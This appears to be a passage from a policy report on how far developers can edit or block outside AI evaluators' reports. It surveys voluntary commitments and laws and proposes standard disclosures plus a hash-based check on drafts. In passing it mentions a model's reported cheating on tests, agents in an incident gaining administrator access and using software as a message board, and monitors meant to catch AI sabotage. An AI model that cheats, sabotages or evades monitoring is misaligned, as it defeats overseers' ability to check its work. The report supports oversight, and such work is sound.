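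He also notes that section 2.2 covers control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman says that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panellist with ties to a maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

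Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access. He is right, but no standard for evaluators could force a developer to invite a critic back. A standard could at most require evaluators to disclose that they are negotiating another engagement, much as FINRA requires of brokerage firms.

### The Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators

The open letter came out on 18 September 2026, days after several chief executives had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter is addressed to developers, whereas AEF-1 mainly sets conditions for evaluators.

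The signatories want embedded evaluators to have "full editorial control" and to publish findings and evidence, "subject only to a time-limited redaction process". A developer could ask for redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. A right to approve publication would break this condition, as would an exit clause that let the developer suppress the findings.

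Developers should also limit the scope of confidentiality agreements and let evaluators be open about their access and "the broader terms of the evaluation". A redaction right is one of those terms, so an evaluator following the letter in good faith would disclose it. But the letter does not explicitly require this, so an evaluator could claim to have complied by writing only that it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement.

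Other conditions would weaken a developer's influence less directly. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should be able to speak directly to the developer's board, so that managers could not hide from the directors a passage they had cut from the public report. Developers should also bring in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to say where their conclusions differ. A developer could not then hide criticism by publishing only the most favourable report, because that report would mention the disagreement.

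The condition on ownership is wider than the one in AEF-1. No frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, even if the evaluator is assessing a different company, though a minority stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire might not count as ownership. Evaluators should also have no other significant business with these companies. A large sale of Apollo Research's monitoring product to a developer whose models it assesses would breach this condition.

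The letter does not specify how many days the redaction process may take or who decides whether an interest is "critical". "Intellectual property" alone could cover much of what METR learned about AI research at Anthropic. The signatories acknowledge that their list is not comprehensive, and want conditions like these to become standard, codified and enforceable.

### What developers have promised

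Until September 2026, developers' commitments to outside evaluation were heavily qualified. Charnock and colleagues quote three companies' published frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic's evaluations are "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind includes external evaluations "as appropriate". This wording does not commit the companies to any particular assessment, or to publishing one.

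The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report uses the same qualification, "where appropriate". One benefit the Forum hopes for is "robust methodological independence". This concerns how outsiders test a model, so an evaluator could choose all its own methods and still need the developer's permission to publish.

OpenAI has since issued guidance on third-party evaluation. According to a summary on DEV Community, a site where programmers post articles, the questions it addresses include how to design tests that reflect real use, which metrics show that safeguards work, how evaluators can check that their findings are reproducible, and what documentation should accompany the results. A note on who could change the evaluator's statement would fit in that documentation.

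In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, with ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that some companies have since published principles for third-party assessments, and links to OpenAI's.

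Amodei's essay dealt with both access and publication, which are separate promises. His list of permitted redactions differs from the Forum's, as the table below shows. His category "commercially sensitive" is broader than the Forum's "intellectual property". For example, a plan to launch a product in March is commercially sensitive but hardly intellectual property. He also includes legal privilege, which the Forum's letter does not. Unlike his list, the letter includes public safety, which covers redacting hazardous information.

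The contracts that followed in November show that a developer can still remove a lot under such a list. Anthropic cut parts of METR's assessment to keep information from competitors. The cuts were consistent with Amodei's list, even though they left readers with little evidence to check. They could also fall within the Forum's list, as intellectual property or perhaps public safety.

| Terms | What the developer may have removed | What limits the power |
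|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Material that touches critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | A time limit, with no number of days |
| Amodei's essay | Security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information | Being unfavourable is not a reason |
| METR's November contract with Anthropic | Any non-public information | METR may share its highest-level conclusions and say that Anthropic made redactions |
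| Apollo's November contract with OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Being unfavourable is not a reason, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic may be following Amodei's rule about unfavourable findings in practice, but METR apparently has no clause to cite if it disagrees with Anthropic. The promises also cover only embedded evaluators, not the narrow reviews that Anthropic can reportedly still block.

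Apollo Research proposes a design that might make wording harder to soften. Evaluators would verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. If the developer has already claimed that its monitoring catches sabotage, the evaluator mainly has to decide whether the evidence supports that claim, and readers can fairly easily spot a milder phrase for "no". The developer could respond by making weaker claims, but readers could see that too if someone compared the new claims with the old ones.

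### Proposals for narrower powers

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consider four options for what the public should learn about an embedded assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence and reasoning. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The evaluator would have editorial control, the developer would have narrow redaction rights, and the evaluator would state whether any redactions were material. The developer would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

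They give a practical argument against relying on summaries. A developer might press an evaluator to leave out a near miss on the grounds that it caused no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. The shorter the report, the more reasonable such a request sounds. But a longer report gives the developer more text to check and more reasons to ask for cuts, which can delay publication.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a detailed report could summarise the terms of the engagement and explain how these limited the evaluators' ability to report findings. That comes close to a duty to disclose the developer's power over the text, but it is only a suggestion and is not among the contents they recommend, which are the scope, findings, evidence, limitations, uncertainties and outstanding recommendations. An evaluator might reasonably list a redaction right under "limitations",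 or might not think of it as one.

Under the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss, readers would learn only the engagement's purpose and dates. They could not tell whether the developer had blocked a report or the two sides had never planned one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement that a review took place could create a false sense of security. Readers who knew that the developer had blocked a report would instead be suspicious, so the clause would protect them better if the evaluator also had to say that the developer had used it. Charnock and colleagues ultimately go further and call for guarantees that developers cannot block findings at all.

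Some findings may be too sensitive to publish but too serious to leave with the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report these first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the concern is not resolved. In exceptional cases, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Findings redacted from the public report could then still reach the government, much as Congress can still read what GAO leaves out of its public reports. Charnock and colleagues expect this government reporting to be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, since developers could decline to take part.

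The auditing proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system within a fixed period to continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. In one variant, the developer writes the public summary. The auditor could write its full report frankly because the public would not see it, but its attestation would only be a yes or no on the developer's summary. Under GovAI's scheme, by contrast, the evaluator writes the public text, so readers see what the evaluator chose to emphasize, except for anything the developer redacted.

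These proposals agree that evaluators should have the final say over findings and that redaction should be narrow. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks, because the same small group of people has produced much of the thinking on this subject. Two of Charnock's co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, signed the Forum's letter, as did Miles Brundage. Stosz chairs the Forum and is one of Brundage's co-authors. Developers have tested only some of these ideas.

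### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and its section on evaluation is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must still show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, and Meta declined.

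An appendix quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This requirement has exceptions for a model similar to one already known to be safe, and for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

The developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, along with any reports available from outside evaluators. It includes the evaluators' reports only as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and in a way that leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings. These conditions can conflict because a developer's approval right, if it has one, is usually part of the confidentiality agreement. An evaluator that has signed such an agreement may already have given up control over publication.

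The public receives a summary of the model report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The developer writes the summary and may leave out whatever would weaken its safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require the developer to list what it omitted.

The strictest rule on developers' powers applies after a model's release. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary,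 for example because publication would increase the risk. This is the clearest limit on an approval right in any of the documents discussed here, since none of the voluntary proposals gives a number of days. It doesn't cover the engagements where developers have most control, because METR and other evaluators usually test a model before its release.

A signatory does not have to tell the public what power it had over an evaluator's text. Whether it can keep that power could depend on what the AI Office accepts as independence. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. If the AI Office decided that an evaluator is not independent when the developer can veto its statements, signatories would have to give up approval rights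 to comply. That would probably help readers more than a disclosure rule.

### American state laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report when they release a new model. The report, which can be part of the system card, must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

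A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The same rule would help readers of an evaluator's report, but it covers only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law. In the invented case of the faulty monitor, the developer would have to describe the cut if it removed the 14 misses from its own report, but not if it used a contract to make the evaluator remove them.

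Under the duty to summarise third-party involvement, a large developer that used an outside evaluator in its risk assessment and then blocked the evaluator's report would still have to disclose that outsiders took part. It would not have to name them or mention the blocked report, so readers might be reassured by a statement that "external evaluators tested this model".

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only the developer's own employees who work on serious risks. It probably doesn't cover an outside evaluator's staff, even when they work in the developer's offices on company laptops. Large developers must also send a state emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, by default every three months. Charnock and colleagues cite this schedule in support of quarterly public reports, though the summaries themselves don't go to the public.

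New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it to largely follow California's law, so it too focuses on what developers publish about themselves and probably doesn't regulate their contracts with evaluators.

Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers, under SB 315, to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. They must also explain in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including having the framework, but does not directly judge whether its models are safe.

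Developers can decline a voluntary evaluation without anyone noticing, but readers know that Illinois requires an audit every year. If the results are public, a missing or unusually thin report should make readers suspicious, as in Grossman's example of the apples. The duty to hire an auditor does not by itself settle who may edit the auditor's report. The word "independent" would support an auditor who refused to let the developer edit it, though a court might have to decide how much protection the word gives.

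Two California bills from 2025 addressed who may evaluate AI. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers or models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them. Neither had become law by the end of that year. Under a scheme like SB 813, a developer would have less reason to dispute an evaluator's wording and more reason to influence the certification decision. A register like the one in AB 1405 would at least give evaluators a reason not to sign statements they knew to be misleading.

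### The White House accord

In late September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented a document of voluntary steps. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR mentions no commitment on what the evaluator may publish. It also reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators face "a lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

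A company could keep this pledge by hiring an evaluator under terms like Apollo's or under those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the developer a right to approve the report. The accord may still lead to more evaluations, and so to more statements whose readers need to know which terms applied.

| Rule | Must readers learn of a developer's power over an evaluator's text? | Redaction |
|---|---|---|
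| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | No | Developers may cut their public summaries. After release, they may not normally hold up an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days |
| California SB 53 | No, only the extent of third-party involvement | Developers may redact their own documents and must describe the cuts |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | Probably much as in California |
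| Illinois SB 315 | Not under the duty to hire an auditor | The duty to hire an auditor does not settle it |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (bills) | Not among their main provisions | Not among their main provisions |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No such pledge reported | No such pledge reported |

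## What should an attestation say about who could edit or block it?

No current rule clearly requires evaluators to tell readers what power a developer had over their text, so any disclosure will have to be voluntary. METR, SecureBio and the investigators of the Hugging Face incident have between them published much of the wording for one, but none has put it all in one note.

### Eight things to disclose

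An evaluator should first say who wrote the text. Readers hold the evaluator responsible for the wording, which makes little sense if the developer drafted part of it. METR's note on Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed authorship well. The evaluator should put any sentence the developer supplied, such as an assurance about how it trained the model, in quotation marks.

The attestation should next list the developer's powers and the content each one covers. "The developer reviewed this report" could mean that the developer received a courtesy copy or that it could veto publication. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol footnote separated what OpenAI could legally block from what both sides expected the review to cover, and other evaluators could do the same. The attestation should also disclose any power the developer had over the scope of the work. For example, Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI chose the dates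 for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the software the agents later used as a message board. The investigators said that checking this was outside their scope.

Readers should also learn which departments reviewed the text and when. A security engineer and a press officer look for different things, and the dates show whether the review held a statement back until after a launch. Wijk and colleagues include a timeline of their drafts. They submitted a draft on 1 August, received feedback the next day and sent a revised version that evening. They submitted a much longer report on 7 August, received feedback and redactions on 12 August, and replied with another version a day later. Few evaluators give this much detail, though recording it takes almost no effort.

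The most useful addition would be a count of the changes the developer requested, and how many the evaluator accepted and refused. The counts should distinguish corrections of fact, removals of confidential details, redactions of hazardous information, and changes to wording or emphasis. Twenty requests to remove confidential details would be unremarkable, but three requests for gentler wording would show that the developer was checking for more than secrets. The evaluator should also count requests that the developer made by phone or later withdrew. Otherwise, the developer could keep the count at zero by calling instead of writing.

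A count of redactions is a crude measure, because one redaction can matter more than fifty others. The evaluator should therefore also say whether any redaction was important, stating separately whether the removed material supported its conclusions and whether a reader would need it to check them. Wijk and colleagues noted redactions where they occurred, but the notes are scattered through a report of about 90 pages. In an appendix, for example, they note that details of a method for estimating when agents acted are omitted to protect intellectual property. A list of redactions at the front would save readers from searching for them.

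An evaluator should say whether the developer could have blocked publication, and whether it could have withdrawn from the evaluation without public notice. METR's Frontier Risk Report disclosed that developers could withdraw this way, and when that option ended.

Payment is easy to report, but an attestation should also give a value for free use of the developer's models. Wijk and colleagues took no money from OpenAI and estimate that they used about $400,000 in free credits over six days. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, which they needed to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts. The credits were therefore partly a form of access. Evaluators should describe the model versions and documents they received, with dates, and say whether they are discussing further work with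 the developer. Stockbrokers must already make a similar disclosure about fees they hope to earn.

Finally, an evaluator should say whether its contract is secret. Paraphrases like "review and approval" leave out who settles disputes and how long a review may take, so it's better to quote the clauses that cover publication. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that contracts explicitly preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, and readers would want to know whether a contract does.

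| What to disclose | Existing practice or new proposal |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Existing, for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| The developer's powers and the content they cover | Existing: METR, Wijk and colleagues |
| Who reviewed the text, and when | Existing in part: METR named the departments, Wijk and colleagues dated their drafts |
| Changes requested, accepted and refused, by kind | New |
| Whether redactions were important | Existing: Wijk and colleagues, METR, SecureBio. A single list at the front is new |
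| Power to block publication or leave silently | Existing: METR, METR |
| Payment, credits and access | Existing: Wijk and colleagues, SecureBio. Disclosing talks about further work is new |
| Whether the contract is secret | New as a standard item, though Wijk and colleagues secured the right to describe their terms |

A favourable report is weaker evidence if the developer could choose it from several, but the list doesn't cover whether the developer hired other evaluators. An evaluator may not know this, so only the developer can disclose it.

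### The GPT-5.6 Sol note in this form

The table below redrafts METR's June 2026 note and footnote. "Not disclosed" means that the public record gives no answer.

| Item | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | METR. Whether OpenAI supplied any wording: not disclosed |
| OpenAI's powers | OpenAI had to approve the post. It could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, but not parts that depended only on information that is now public. Both sides informally expected a check for confidentiality and intellectual property. Whether anyone wrote this down: not disclosed |
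| Who reviewed the text, and when | OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Dates: not disclosed |
| Changes requested, accepted and refused | Numbers and kinds: not disclosed. METR made no changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone, and no others that it considered problematic |
| Important redactions | None that METR considered problematic. Whether OpenAI removed evidence that readers would need to check the conclusions: not disclosed |
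| Blocking and silent exit | OpenAI could block the conclusions described above. Whether it could have left silently: not disclosed |
| Payment, credits and access | No payment, under METR's general policy. Value of free model use: not disclosed. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide and questionnaire answers. Dates of access: not disclosed. Talks about further work: not disclosed |
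| The contract | "A standard NDA". Its text: not disclosed. Whether METR may publish it: not disclosed |

Eleven answers are missing. This doesn't suggest that METR hid anything, since nobody had set out these questions for it, and its note was already franker than most. METR could probably supply most of the answers without OpenAI's help, because it knows when it sent the draft, how many comments came back and whether it refused any. If its contract prevents it from answering a question, saying so would be more informative than leaving the answer blank.

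The lack of an answer about evidence matters most for the two reassuring findings, which depended on material from OpenAI. Readers have less reason to discount METR's time-horizon estimates, because anyone with the released model can try to reproduce them.

### Wording for an attestation without published results

An attestation gives readers no results to check, so it should contain the whole disclosure. In the invented case of the faulty monitor, the evaluator could write:

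> We tested the developer's internal monitoring system from 2 to 20 March. We conclude that the evidence does not support the developer's claim that the system would catch sabotage. We are not publishing our results because they would show how to evade the system. We wrote this statement, and our contract let the developer remove non-public information from it. The developer could not change our conclusion, block the statement or withdraw without our disclosing it. The developer's legal and security staff received a draft on 1 April and replied on 8 April. At their request, we corrected two facts and removed three confidential details, one of which was important to our conclusion. We refused their request to soften one sentence. The developer did not pay us, but it gave us free use of its models, worth about $30,000. We are discussing another engagement with it. The parts of our contract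 that cover this statement are on our website, and we were free to answer every point above.

If the developer held an approval right, the second paragraph would instead need to end with "The developer could have stopped this statement by refusing consent. It consented on 8 April." An evaluator shouldn't shorten this to "the developer approved this statement", because readers could think the developer merely agreed with it.

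People will also quote the conclusion without the rest of the statement. Redwood Research's website has a short version of the Hugging Face investigation, in which Wijk and colleagues state the limits on their scope and that OpenAI paid them nothing. They don't mention OpenAI's right to redact or the free credits, which are both in the full report. Evaluators could prevent this by writing one sentence to include in every summary, press release and social media post. Here it would be "The developer could remove confidential material from this statement but could not block it, and one removal was important to our conclusion."

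### Hard cases

If the developer held a right but didn't use it, the evaluator should report both facts, as in "The developer could have blocked this statement but requested no changes." A reader needs to know about an unused right to interpret the evaluator's other work under the same contract, including any report that is never published.

A running total would help with those missing reports. An evaluator could write that it had drafted nine statements under approval rights and published eight. But the total could identify the developer that blocked the ninth, because few companies build the most capable models. To avoid this, an evaluator could wait to publish a total until it had worked with enough developers that readers couldn't tell which one had blocked a statement.

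Mentioning a redaction can itself reveal the secret. If the evaluator writes that the developer removed its description of a second monitoring system, an attacker learns that there are two. The evaluator could instead write that the developer removed "one detail of how the monitoring works". Wijk and colleagues did something similar when they replaced part of an agent's name with "[big]", because OpenAI considered the full name to contain intellectual property. The agent had a larger budget than its predecessor, so the label apparently kept that important fact while hiding the exact budget.

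If even a vague description would reveal too much, the evaluator could write only that the developer removed something important, as Wijk and colleagues were prepared to do. If it can't say even that, it shouldn't sign a reassuring statement when the missing fact would make readers less reassured. It could still give its findings to the developer in private.

An evaluator that describes a classified finding may be committing a crime, and sometimes it can't even say that the finding exists. "The developer requested no changes" would then be true but misleading, so the evaluator should disclose the government's powers separately. It could include the same sentence in every statement: "A government may require us to withhold classified material, and we may be unable to say whether it has." Because the sentence never varies, readers couldn't tell from it whether anything was withheld, but they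 would learn that the developer isn't the only possible editor. The evaluator could also say who has read the full version, such as a legislative committee with security clearance.

If only some details are classified, the evaluator can still explain what it tested and how. The Canadian institute gives similar advice on hazardous material, which is to state an evaluation's purpose and method and withhold the dangerous details. UK AISI calls this "selective disclosure".

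When an evaluator's passage appears inside a system card, the developer decides where it goes and what surrounds it. The evaluator should ask for a contractual promise that the developer will either print the disclosure within the passage or leave the whole passage out, and the evaluator should publish the same text on its own website. The passage should also include the sentence "We have not reviewed any other description of our work in this document." That sentence would have helped readers of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and Wijk and colleagues gave a similar warning about OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident.

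Some contracts make their own terms confidential. An evaluator should negotiate an exception before it signs, as Wijk and colleagues did. If it has already signed, it should answer "we may not say" to any question the contract bars it from answering, so that readers don't take its silence to mean the developer lacks the power in question.

A strict contract could forbid even that answer. The evaluator could then leave out the last clause of the model wording, "we were free to answer every point above". If every other statement included that clause, attentive readers would notice it was missing. Some internet companies have hinted at secret government orders in the same way. But most readers would miss the omission, and a developer might argue that it breaches the contract. An evaluator in this position should probably not publish an attestation.

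### How to check that no conclusion changed

METR says that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post did not change its conclusions. Readers can't check this because they have only the final text. A trusted third party could compare the draft with the final version under a confidentiality agreement, but it would first need to know that the draft was genuine. OpenAI received the draft and could expose a fake, but it would have little reason to do so if the fake understated OpenAI's influence.

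A *cryptographic hash* can rule out such a fake. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files that give the same string.

1. It finishes its draft *d* before anyone at the developer has read it. It generates a long random value *r* and computes *h* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *d*), where ‖ means that the draft follows directly after the random value.
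2. It publishes *h* with the date, somewhere it can't alter the record later. It keeps *r* and *d* secret.
3. It sends *d* to the developer and logs each change that the developer requests.
4. It publishes its final statement *f* and prints *h* beneath it.
5. It gives *r*, *d*, *f* and the log to the third party, which recomputes the hash and checks that it equals *h*. The third party then compares *d* with *f* and publishes a finding on whether any conclusion changed and whether the log is accurate.

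The random value prevents readers from guessing the draft. Without it, a reader who knew every word of an evaluator's draft except how many of 40 staged attempts the monitor missed could write out all 41 possible versions, hash each one and see which matched the published string. With a random 256-bit value added, the reader would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values (about 10⁷⁷) with each version.

If the hashes match, the draft the third party read is the one the evaluator had when it published *h*, so the evaluator can't have added the developer's softer wording afterwards to hide the change. If the third party then finds the same conclusions in both versions, readers have good evidence that the developer's review didn't change them.

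A matching hash doesn't show that the draft was honest or correct. An evaluator would still pass the check if it had softened its verdict or informally discussed its conclusions with the developer before computing the hash. It would help to also hash the evaluator's private verdict on the day testing ends, but the evaluator could soften that too.

If evaluators work on a developer's premises, the developer could read a draft before they have finished it. Wijk and colleagues wrote part of their first draft at OpenAI, and OpenAI sent the unfinished document to the evaluators' own accounts the next morning. An evaluator could compute the hash on site each evening and take away the 64 characters, which reveal nothing about the text. If the contract requires the evaluator to delete its notes, the draft and the random value would have to go to the third party first. Charnock and colleagues list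 escrow, leaving material with a neutral holder, among the ways to handle evaluators' notes.

An evaluator could also cheat by publishing hashes of several drafts and later revealing only the one closest to the final text. It should therefore number its hashes and say how many it has published for each statement.

Comparing drafts may not show why a text changed. The draft that Wijk and colleagues submitted on 7 August drew on about 285 transcripts. OpenAI's own check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the company later supplied far more. A third party that compared the August drafts with the published report would find many differences, most of them probably due to better evidence. The evaluator could make the reasons clearer by publishing a hash for every version it sends and logging new evidence separately from the developer's comments. The third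 party would then compare each version with the next.

Deciding whether a conclusion changed also takes judgment. An edit might change "We do not think the claim is justified" to "the claim is not yet fully justified". To test whether that matters, the third party could give each version to different experts, without telling them which came first, and ask how likely the monitor is to catch sabotage. The same test would also detect the effect of moving a damaging finding from the summary to page 40.

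The developer would have to accept the choice of third party, because the third party would see everything in the draft. Another evaluator might be the best qualified but might depend on the same developer for access. A government institute or an accounting firm might be less dependent, but an accounting firm would need technical help. A published hash would stay on the record if the developer blocked the statement, so a developer that had negotiated a silent exit would object. The evaluator could leave the hash with the third party instead, but then the public would have no sign that the draft existed.

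### Would fuller disclosure do more harm than good?

METR accepted OpenAI's terms because it thought early evaluations should avoid the friction of formal oversight. The same worry reasonably applies to the hash procedure, which needs a third party, another confidentiality agreement and someone's time. The procedure makes most sense for important attestations without published results, and a small evaluator could skip it for a report that includes its data.

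The rest of the disclosure takes little extra work. The evaluator already has most of the facts on the day it publishes, and it mainly needs the developer to agree that it may disclose them. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates to avoid drafting each agreement from scratch, and a template could include that permission. Wijk and colleagues published their terms, a dated timeline and an estimate of their credits 28 days after agreeing on the scope of an unusually complicated investigation. The developer doesn't have to give up any power to allow disclosure. A pilot that gives the developer an approval right could use the same form to disclose that right.

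The more serious problem is that a developer may decide not to invite outside evaluators if it expects readers to learn about every request it makes. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

How much a developer minds having these counts published will probably depend on what they count. It loses little if readers learn that it asked the evaluator to remove a dozen trade secrets. A refused request to soften a verdict is embarrassing, and publishing the number of refusals might lead developers to make fewer such requests, which would be good. It might also lead evaluators to refuse less often, to avoid embarrassing a developer they want to work with again. An evaluator that found it was losing access because of the counts could drop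 them and still describe the developer's powers. That would be a loss, because nobody outside would know how the developer had used those powers.

If a developer won't allow even that description, the evaluator can still test the model and report privately, and the developer can fix what it finds. Readers lose little if the unpublished statement is an attestation without results, since they couldn't have told whether a favourable verdict had changed during review. They would have lost more if METR had never published its GPT-5.6 Sol post, which included its own test results and an account of the model's cheating. An evaluator should be willing to publish a report with incomplete disclosure if readers can check much of the evidence, but should refuse to sign an attestation without results on the same terms. If evaluators agreed on this through the AI Evaluator Forum, for example by adding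 the questions to the AEF-1 checklist, a developer couldn't avoid them by choosing a less demanding evaluator from the group.

Disclosures can also turn into boilerplate. METR's notes on its November 2025 and June 2026 reports were almost identical, so readers of one had little reason to read the other. Dates, counts and dollar amounts are harder to reuse, because an evaluator that copied them from an earlier report would be making false statements. Specific details may also attract more attention. A comment on METR's Substack summary of the Frontier Risk Report suggested that the footnote about silent exits and redactions might be its most important part. One comment is weak evidence, and the experiments with physicians suggest that many readers will ignore even a good disclosure.

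Regulators, journalists and other evaluators could still use the attestation, because answers in a standard form are easy to compare. If an evaluator reported in thirty consecutive statements that it had refused no requests, someone would eventually ask whether the developers had asked for unusually little or the evaluator had agreed to everything.
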